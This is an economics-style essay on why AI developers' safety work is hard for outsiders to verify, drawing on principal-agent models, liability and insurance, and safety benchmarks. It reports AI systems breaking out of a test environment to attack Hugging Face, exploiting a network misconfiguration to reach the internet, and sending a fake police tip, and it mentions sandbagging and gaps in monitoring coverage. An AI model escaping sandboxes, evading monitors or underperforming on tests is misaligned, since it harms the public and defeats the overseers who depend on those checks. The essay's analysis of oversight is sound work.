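# Incentives for AI safety work that outsiders cannot verify

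## What safety work is and what outsiders can see of it

AI safety work is work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including research, testing, monitoring and decisions to delay a release. The companies that build the most capable systems do most of it in-house and publish some of it, and outsiders have to guess at the rest. "Outsiders" here means everyone without access to a developer's internal records, including the public, regulators, donors, most investors, customers and rival developers. Economists have long studied relationships, such as insurance and employment, in which one party depends on another to take care but cannot see whether it does. Their models help explain what might make an AI developer careful when nobody outside can check.

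### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, outsiders could not even confirm whether one prominent safety team still existed. OpenAI (2025) described the job of its Preparedness team as forecasting and measuring what the most advanced models could do and what catastrophes might follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company disbanded the team at the end of July. Its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository that much of open-source AI depends on.

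On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied the story, saying that the company had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget and The Next Web had both repeated the Financial Times report. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness. The Next Web left its article as it was, under a note saying that the Financial Times had reported much the same arrangement as OpenAI now described. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

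The remaining dispute was whether that arrangement still amounted to a team. Facts in OpenAI's internal records would help settle it, such as how many people assess catastrophic risk, how much computing power they get and whether any of them can delay a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, lists a Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to the framework. The August statement did not mention that post.

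Outsiders can use an organisation chart as a proxy for safety effort they cannot see. But even a full chart would not have shown whether OpenAI had become less careful, which was the question behind the dispute. The Next Web gave both readings. A single team holds the whole picture, and regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can point to it afterwards. But a central team can also end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may know the models better. The same doubt applies to an earlier change. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president.

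### The work and its visible part

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts safety work by the stages of a model's life. During research, staff confine models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal use, they test a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitor what it does. At release, they add protections against misuse by customers. When something goes wrong, they investigate and disclose it.

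Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model the policy covers to estimate whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour. The panel reviews one report on the test results and another on the planned protections. The policy addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

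Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the company's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

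Safety work also includes deciding to wait. In the same August post, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited access to the internet, after which the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document.

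Each of these activities has a part that outsiders can see and a part that they cannot.

| Safety work | What outsiders can see | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Published papers and shared test methods | Unpublished results; staff time and computing power |
| Testing | Reports that accompany a model's release | Tests that nobody ran; how hard the testers tried |
| Monitoring | The company's description of its system | Which training runs it covers; alarms that staff dismissed |
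| Delay | Pauses that the company announces | Warnings that executives overruled |

Outsiders can see some safety work. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability and that it had strengthened its protections accordingly. Regulators get more than the public does. The OpenAI governance document provides for a formal report on each covered model and for notices to the authorities about serious incidents. But OpenAI's own staff analyse whether an incident meets the legal test for reporting, and to protect intellectual property or safety, the OpenAI framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes.

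The best evidence of how much safety work outsiders cannot see comes from a gap that OpenAI itself disclosed. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that before the summer of 2026 it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. An outsider who knew only that the company monitored its models could not have known which runs it left out. According to The Next Web, the breakout that ended at Hugging Face went on for months before anyone caught it.

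Pauses are also hard for outsiders to judge. They usually learn of a pause from the company and have to take its word for the reason, because a delay for safety looks the same from outside as any other delay. The public knows that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because OpenAI announced it, first through Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not say who had made the decision. Anthropic also delayed a round of training by six weeks but said that the delay was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

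Outsiders may be unable to check a number even after a developer publishes it. OpenAI has proposed that developers base common safety limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has published its own models' scores. InfoCom noted that those scores come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

### Principals, agents and hidden effort

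Economists call the party that wants something done the principal, and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more about how the work was done. A patient is a principal and the surgeon is the agent, just as the public is a principal and an AI developer is the agent. Hidden effort is effort that the principal cannot see and so cannot reward directly. It leads to moral hazard, in which the agent has a reason to take less care than the principal would want, because care is burdensome and the reward is the same with or without it.

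The principal can still reward things that tend to accompany effort, such as a published safety report. How well this works depends on how closely the report reflects the effort and whether an agent could produce it without that effort.

Seeing the effort would not solve everything either, because a fact can be observable without being verifiable. It is observable if a party can see it, and verifiable if that party can also prove it to a court or another third party. Suppose a chief executive promises a team of testers a bonus if they search a new model thoroughly for dangerous abilities. The executive sits near the team, reads its logs, asks questions, and after a month knows that the search was thorough, but refuses to pay. The testers can show a judge how many hours they worked and how many prompts they tried, but a careless team could have reached the same totals. Because the testers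 cannot prove in court what the executive observed, they have to rely on the executive to keep the promise.

Outsiders can verify such a fact only if someone keeps a record and someone sets a standard to judge it against. OpenAI moved some way towards this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, and other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The records may therefore improve well before there is an agreed standard for judging them.

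### A chain with hidden effort at every link

"The public" and "the developer" are shorthand for a longer chain of parties. The public and its regulators rely on a company's board, or on its trustees if it has them. The board relies on the executives, who rely on the safety staff. Each party in the middle is an agent of the party above and a principal to the party below.

OpenAI's written rules make the lines of authority unusually easy to trace. Under its April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release, and also decides what resources the work gets. That person may act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee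 can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. The company's May 2026 governance document still refers readers to this part of the framework.

The public cannot see how closely OpenAI's directors examine safety work. The committee can demand reports and the board can overturn a release, but OpenAI has committed to publishing the tests, their results and its reasoning for a major release, not what the directors asked or how long they spent. The directors themselves depend heavily on what executives show them. They can read a report on the tests that staff ran without learning that the safety team did not get computing power it requested.

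When testers find nothing dangerous, even the executives may be unable to tell from the report whether the model is harmless or the search was shallow. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods may reveal more later. It also lists "sandbagging", the possibility that a model performs differently under test than in real use, which makes a clean result even harder to interpret.

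A diligent safety team can therefore work inside a careless company, and a lax team inside a careful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a dangerous flaw. A diligent team finds it nine times in ten, and a lax team three times in ten. A careful company that hears of the flaw fixes it or holds the release nine times in ten, and a careless company two times in ten. Stopping the flaw takes both steps, so the chances multiply. The diligent team stops it 81% of the time in the careful company and 18% in the careless one. The lax team stops it 27% of the time in the careful company and 6% in the careless one. Even an outsider who is certain that the team is diligent cannot tell whether the chance of stopping the flaw is 81% or 18%. Replacing a lax team with a diligent one adds 54 percentage points in the careful company but only 12 in the careless one, so hiring good safety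 researchers helps less when executives are less likely to act on what they find.

Accusations from inside AI companies are often about how executives treat safety. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team and left in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", as The Next Web reported. Leike was in a position to observe the executives, but outsiders cannot verify his charge. Even if it is true, the safety staff could still have done excellent work.

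Rival developers see no more of this chain than other outsiders do. InfoCom reported that OpenAI has complained of making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI's own framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. To confirm it, OpenAI would need to learn about the competitor's hidden safety work.

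### Hidden effort and hidden intentions

Much public argument about AI companies concerns their sincerity. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gave up human control. The statement is about what they want, so even readers who believe it cannot tell from it how many tests OpenAI will run next month.

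Outsiders cannot see a developer's intentions either, which economists treat as a separate problem of hidden characteristics. A developer with no interest in safety may test at length because it fears a lawsuit, while one that sincerely wants to be careful may cut its testing short because a rival is about to release. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it argued for common standards, A News reported. Evidence about a developer's intentions is therefore weak evidence about its actions, and vice versa. People can also agree on an act while they dispute the motive, as OpenAI and three safety researchers whom it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 do in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

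A principal who cannot see an agent's intentions tries to choose the right agent from the start, and looks for signs that an insincere one would not find worth faking. If the agent's effort is hidden instead, the principal tries to change what the agent gains from taking care, or to see more of the work.

Do penalties, pay, personal conviction or the company's legal form give a developer and its staff enough reason to take care over safety when outsiders cannot see whether they do? Which of the signs that outsiders can see, such as public commitments, employees' warnings and auditors' findings, reflect that care closely enough to be trusted?

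## Why penalties for disasters give weak incentives for care

A principal who cannot see an agent's effort can still reward or punish the agent for the results. For AI developers, this mostly means paying for the harm their systems cause. In the autumn of 2026, senior US officials preferred this approach to new safety rules. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes the Treasury secretary telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make developers liable for what they build. Economists' models of hidden effort suggest that such penalties work well for frequent, modest harms but badly for rare disasters.

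### Paying for results

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, set out the standard model. An agent privately chooses how much effort to make, and effort and luck together produce a result. The principal sees only the result and fixes in advance how the agent's pay will depend on it. The pay rule has to give the agent a reason to make the effort and offer enough for the agent to accept the job.

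Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, reduces the problem to a choice between high and low effort. Let s(x) be the pay for result x, u the agent's utility from money, and c(H) and c(L) the costs of high and low effort. The agent chooses high effort if

E[u(s(x)) | high] − c(H) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | low] − c(L).

The best pay rule that meets this condition has the form

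1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f(x | low)/f(x | high)],

where f gives the probability of result x under each level of effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. The left side rises with pay when the agent dislikes risk. Pay is therefore higher after results that are more likely under high effort, and lower after results that point to low effort.

Making an agent's pay depend on results is costly because luck also affects results, and the agent would rather avoid that risk. In Holmström's 1979 example, a repairman's work affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. With the values Holmström chose, the repairman makes half the effort he would make if the owner could watch. An agent that does not mind risk can take the whole gain or loss, and will then choose the right effort even when no one is watching. A law that makes developers pay for all the harm they cause relies on the same reasoning,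 which holds only if they can pay.

The model also implies what economists call the informativeness principle. An extra signal is worth using if and only if it provides information about effort that the result did not. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed sum for any break-in and cover the rest, because the size of the loss provides no information about the precautions. Other agents' outcomes can also help separate effort from luck. If a flaw in widely used software led to breaches at every AI developer in the same month, a breach at one of them would be weaker evidence of carelessness.

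### What a disaster reveals, and what a clean record reveals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety work costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The developer cares only about its expected profit. Taking care lowers its expected penalty by 1% of the penalty P, so care pays only if

0.01 × P ≥ $200 million, or P ≥ $20 billion.

A firm that can pay only $5 billion will treat any larger fine as a fine of $5 billion. If care costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, it saves the firm an average of only $50 million a year in fines, so the firm skips it. For a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage, the same care would spare the public an average of $5 billion a year, 25 times what it costs.

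In this example, a richer developer that could pay $20 billion would take care. But the necessary penalty grows quickly when precautions are expensive or reduce the risk only slightly. If delaying a release costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the penalty has to reach $2 trillion.

Outsiders would learn little by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. In the first example, a careless firm has a 67% chance of getting through twenty years without a disaster, and a careful firm has an 82% chance. Twenty years without a disaster therefore multiply the odds that the firm is careful by (0.99/0.98)^20, or about 1.23. Someone who started at even odds would end up 55% confident that the firm was careful, and would need about 227 years without a disaster to reach odds of ten to one.

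A disaster is stronger evidence, but it only doubles the odds that the firm was careless. If half of all firms were careful, a third of disasters would still happen to careful firms.

The economist James Mirrlees found a case in which harsh penalties for rare results work almost perfectly. Holmström explains that this depends on the worst results being overwhelming evidence of low effort and on the principal being able to punish the agent without limit. Neither condition holds in the example, where a disaster is only twice as likely at the careless firm and the firm's assets cap the punishment.

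### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages that a court awards. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such a party has too little reason to avoid dangerous activities or to carry them out carefully. For example, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer faces similar choices about whether to train a dangerous model and how carefully to test it.

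The incentive also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive, because proper care frees it from liability altogether. In the example, the firm with $5 billion would face an expected penalty of $100 million a year if careless and nothing if careful, so care would save it $100 million instead of $50 million, which is still too little. A firm would need $10 billion to have enough incentive to take care under negligence, compared with $20 billion under strict liability.

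Negligence has this advantage only if courts can distinguish careful firms from careless ones, and outsiders usually cannot verify a developer's care. A court applying strict liability needs to establish only that the developer's system caused the harm.

### Blame that courts cannot assign

A firm may also escape a penalty that it could afford. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from insolvency, whereas earlier writers had tended to treat the two as one. If courts hold the responsible firm liable for only one disaster in four, the $20 billion penalty in the example has to rise to $80 billion to keep the expected penalty the same.

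Courts may not know whom to blame when an AI agent causes damage. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer must be. The developer and the business that deploys a model both shape what it does. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable.

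*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that liability is hard to establish after an accident because developers disclose so little about their testing and management. The paper finds it helpful that US law does not always excuse a firm for following common practice. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for the lack of a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer to a voluntary safety standard that its rivals ignore.

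Some disasters would be too large for any court to remedy. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where the harm could exceed what the whole industry could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which speeds compensation but does not limit the damage. In the extreme case, a disaster would leave no court to award damages and nobody to claim them. The threat of a penalty would then give a developer no reason to take care, though fear of dying in the disaster still might.

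### Proposals for AI liability

Recent US proposals differ in how much a court would need to know about a developer's care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to install reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew or should have known what their AI agents could do, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Shavell had suggested criminal penalties because prison can deter people who have too little money at stake, though he noted that it is costly. The court would still have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable.

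In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would at least make developers, who hold the records, produce the evidence. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

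Other proposals would make developers liable however much care they took. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect and could recover from any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model. These rules would make blame easier to assign, but a developer with $5 billion of assets could still pay no more than $5 billion. As the example showed, a developer needs more assets under strict liability than under negligence to have the same incentive for care.

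The RISE Act would instead protect developers from civil suits if they published details of their training data, testing and known failures, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Developers who acted recklessly or failed to keep the documents current would lose the protection. The public would give up a penalty in exchange for information, which is worthwhile only if the information shows how careful developers were.

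The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* that Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Kierans and colleagues note that Europe's proposed AI Liability Directive was abandoned in early 2025.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance premiums would make a developer pay for risk in advance instead of after a disaster that might bankrupt it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person would pay $1,000 on average. A policy covering $500,000 would cost $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of harm the activity causes on average.

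Whether insurance also encourages care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the law requires the $5 billion firm in the earlier example to buy $20 billion of cover, enough to pay the whole award after a disaster. A fair premium is $400 million a year for a careless firm and $200 million for a careful one. If the insurer can tell whether the firm is careful, care saves the firm $200 million and just pays for itself. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way, and because the policy pays for the disaster, the firm loses even the $50 million incentive it had without insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper proved that, in general, a firm with full cover from an insurer that cannot observe care takes no care. His later paper found that requiring firms to hold minimum assets may work better in that situation, although it shuts out some poorer firms whose activities would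 do more good than harm.

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to examine developers closely because their own money is at stake. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on crash prevention. But car insurers have records of many crashes, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests borrowing from the US terrorism-insurance programme, in which the Treasury describes an imagined attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. That helps insurers estimate the size of a loss, but to reward care they also need to know how much a particular developer's precautions reduce the chance of it.

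Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Stetler (2025) proposes in *Reinsuring AI* to combine compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal backing for the most extreme ones. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani and two co-authors (2026) propose a mutual insurer that would enforce standards on frontier developers and have them review one another's incidents. Trout, a co-author, works for an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The proposal does address the central weakness, since rival developers are better equipped than an ordinary insurer to recognise careless work, but they would first have to let one another see their work.

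### Fining smaller accidents

Supporters of liability have a good reply to the objection that disasters are rare. Regulators need not wait for one, because near misses and smaller accidents already happen. The attack on Hugging Face was one such accident, and in October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. None of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

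When accidents are frequent, care is easier to encourage with fines and easier to infer from a firm's record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careless developer has 20 minor incidents a year and a careful one has 10. A fine of $20 million per incident would cost the careless developer an extra $200 million a year. That equals the full cost of care in the earlier example, and a firm with $5 billion can pay the fines. If incidents occur independently, a single year with 10 of them multiplies the odds that the firm is careful by about 21, compared with 1.23 for twenty years without a disaster.

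This works only if the same care prevents both minor incidents and disasters. A pending New Jersey bill would fine chatbot providers $5,000 for each violation of rules on matters such as privacy and content, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Such fines could improve chatbots without revealing much about whether a developer can contain a model that tries to break into other computers. If an agent escapes a test environment and does little damage, the escape is better evidence of this, because the safeguards that failed would also have to stop a more dangerous model.

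Fines can also punish the developers that look hardest for incidents. Suppose the fine is $20 million per incident. If a careful firm detects and reports all 10 of its incidents while a careless one detects and reports only 5 of its 20, the careful firm pays $200 million and the careless one $100 million. A regulator could correct this by fining unreported incidents more heavily, whether or not the developer knew of them. If one in ten unreported incidents is discovered, the fine for each of those has to be at least $200 million to make reporting worthwhile.

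US officials have moved in this direction. After Anthropic's disclosure, a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and said that it would not tolerate delay, Eastland reported, but it did not specify the consequences. Anthropic's own draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Both rules depend on someone other than the developer, such as a victim, an employee or an inspector, being able to discover what the developer left out.

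## How rewards for measurable work draw effort away from safety

Fines and insurance premiums act on a company as a whole, but managers decide what to reward within it, and some work is much easier to measure than the rest. After a training run, staff can quickly score a model's coding or mathematics on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A search for dangerous behaviour that finds nothing is much harder to score. A bonus for capability work can therefore reduce safety work, even if nobody wants it to.

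### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed wage would do less damage. The standard model of hidden effort can't be used to settle this dispute because it includes only one task. Holmström and Milgrom modeled an agent with several tasks that compete for attention, and found that the opponents could be right.

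A small version, with invented numbers, shows why. An engineer at an AI developer divides effort between capability work, c, which the company can measure, and safety work, s, which it cannot. The company pays a bonus b for each unit of c. It pays nothing for s, but the engineer cares about safety and values each unit at m. The effort costs the engineer ½(c² + s²) + gcs, where a positive g means that work on one task makes the other more tiring. The engineer chooses c and s to maximise

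bc + ms − ½(c² + s²) − gcs.

At the best choice, a little more of either task costs exactly what it brings in:

b = c + gs and m = s + gc.

Substituting c = b − gs into the second equation gives

s = (m − gb)/(1 − g²), and in the same way c = (b − gm)/(1 − g²).

Let m = 0.4 and g = 0.5. With a bonus of 0.4, the engineer does 0.27 units each of capability work and safety work. Doubling the bonus to 0.8 raises capability work to 0.8 and cuts safety work to zero, even though the engineer cares as much about safety as before. The engineer is also working harder overall, so a manager watching hours and benchmark scores would see only an improvement.

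The result depends on g. If capability work made safety work easier, with g = −0.5, the same rise in the bonus would increase safety work from 0.8 to 1.07. Some tasks may be like this, since an engineer who has trained an AI system knows where to look for its faults. But the tasks have to make each other easier for the engineer. A safer system may well sell better, which makes safety and capability complements for the company, but in the model that doesn't stop them from competing for the engineer's time.

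### Weaker bonuses

One remedy is to pay less for the work that the company can measure. In the small version, as long as the engineer does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

b = (P − gQ)/(1 + rσ²(1 − g²)),

where P and Q are the values to the company of a unit of capability work and a unit of safety work, r is the engineer's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. If there is no luck and P and Q both equal 1, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the engineer had no safety work to neglect. If Q is 2, the best bonus is zero. A company that would pay for only a small part of a disaster will put too low a value on Q, and so will set a higher bonus than the public would want.

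Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. The homeowner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder rushing to earn the bonus would skimp on both. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can reward speed with less risk. A fixed wage works only if people will do some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, as many safety staff may be willing to do.

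An AI developer that wanted to weaken the incentive to favor capability work would have to change more than pay, because promotions, access to computing power and credit for successful launches also reward that work. Abolishing cash bonuses could leave most of the incentive in place.

### Separate safety teams

Another remedy is to split the job. Holmström and Milgrom found that even when two workers are identical, a firm may do best to give one the easily measured tasks with a strong bonus and the other the hard-to-measure tasks with a weak one. In the example, two engineers with mixed jobs and a bonus of 0.8 do no safety work. If one of them is assigned only safety work, that engineer does 0.4 units, however large the other's bonus is.

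The usual objection to a separate safety team is that it loses influence over products. Holmström and Milgrom conceded that their model exaggerates how freely a firm can divide tasks, because the worker who produces the output often determines its quality too. Much AI safety work is like this, since the engineers who choose a model's training data and rewards shape its behaviour, and a separate team may only be able to test the result and recommend changes.

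Suppose, in the example, that the product team acts on only a fraction of a separate safety team's work, and the rest has no effect. Splitting the jobs then increases the amount of safety work that has an effect only if that fraction is large enough.

| Bonus for capability work | Safety work by two engineers with mixed jobs | Fraction of a separate team's work that must take effect for the split to be better |
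|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | No fraction is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | More than two-thirds |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | More than one-third |
| 0.8 | 0 | Any |

The case for a separate team is therefore strongest in a company that rewards capability heavily. But the same rewards make the product team less willing to listen, because fixing a flaw takes time and earns no bonus. The separate team therefore needs power that does not depend on the product team's goodwill, such as the authority to hold a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

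There is too little evidence from AI companies to settle the matter. Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety is what the objection predicts, but it is one former employee's account. OpenAI's reported merger of safety and research in July 2026 gave up some separation to bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was wise because they cannot see how strongly the company rewards capability work or how often its engineers had acted on the safety team's findings.

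### Limits on other tasks

An employer can also forbid activities that compete for a worker's attention. Holmström and Milgrom studied personal business during office hours, such as private phone calls, which may be easier to ban than to limit. They found that bans should be widest where the main job is hardest to measure, so an official on a fixed salary should face more rules than a salesperson on commission. They also found that it may make sense to ban a valuable activity while allowing a less valuable one, if workers would spend too long on the valuable one.

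By the same logic, a developer might bar its safety researchers from helping with product launches, even though an hour of that help could be worth more than an hour of testing. Launches come with deadlines and grateful colleagues, so they could take up far more hours than they should. In the example, barring the engineer from capability work brings safety work back to 0.4, whatever the size of the bonus. But the company loses the help, and the researchers lose a chance to learn how the product works.

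Rules can restrain the product team too. Requiring engineers to finish certain tests before release stops them from skipping those tests to save time, but it cannot make anyone search hard for problems.

### When safety has a score

All these remedies assume that nobody can measure safety work. A developer that could measure it could pay for it as well. Many safety benchmarks exist, and rewarding good scores would help if the scores rose mainly because of safety work.

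*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that for about half of the safety benchmarks it studied, higher scores probably did not show progress on safety separate from general capability. The researchers combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then measured how closely the models' capability rankings matched their safety rankings. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Across chat models, the correlation was 0.82 for a test of everyday ethics and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68. A developer could therefore raise some "safety" scores just by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

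A reward for a safety score that rises with capability work is a second bonus for that work. If the company in the example pays 0.4 for capability work and another 0.4 for a score that rises one for one with it, the total bonus for capability work is 0.8 and safety work falls to zero.

Other benchmarks would make better targets because a developer cannot improve their scores merely by making a model more capable. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (−0.67), and somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (−0.28 to −0.43).

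*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and reports further problems. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. One of them, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not say, but a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. Desai and colleagues caution that benchmarks can disagree without being badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Even if the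 benchmarks are well made, a company that rewards one of these scores would be neglecting the others.

On some safety benchmarks, a model can outscore others without exercising any judgement. The benchmark R-Judge asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, because 53% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

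### The safety work that has no score

Better scoring rules would fix R-Judge, but they would not help with dangers that nobody has written a test for. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks, with tests fixed in advance. Two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, so a mild failure usually counted as much as a serious one. If managers reward these scores, the two-task problem reappears inside the safety team, where c is now safety work on known failures and s is the search for new ones.

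There may never be a good way to score some safety work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that capability researchers can train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers cannot release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they study proxies and have to judge what those imply. Checking the code for an experiment is fairly easy, but it is much harder to check the judgement that fifty experiments together show a model is safe to release, because all fifty may share a mistaken assumption.

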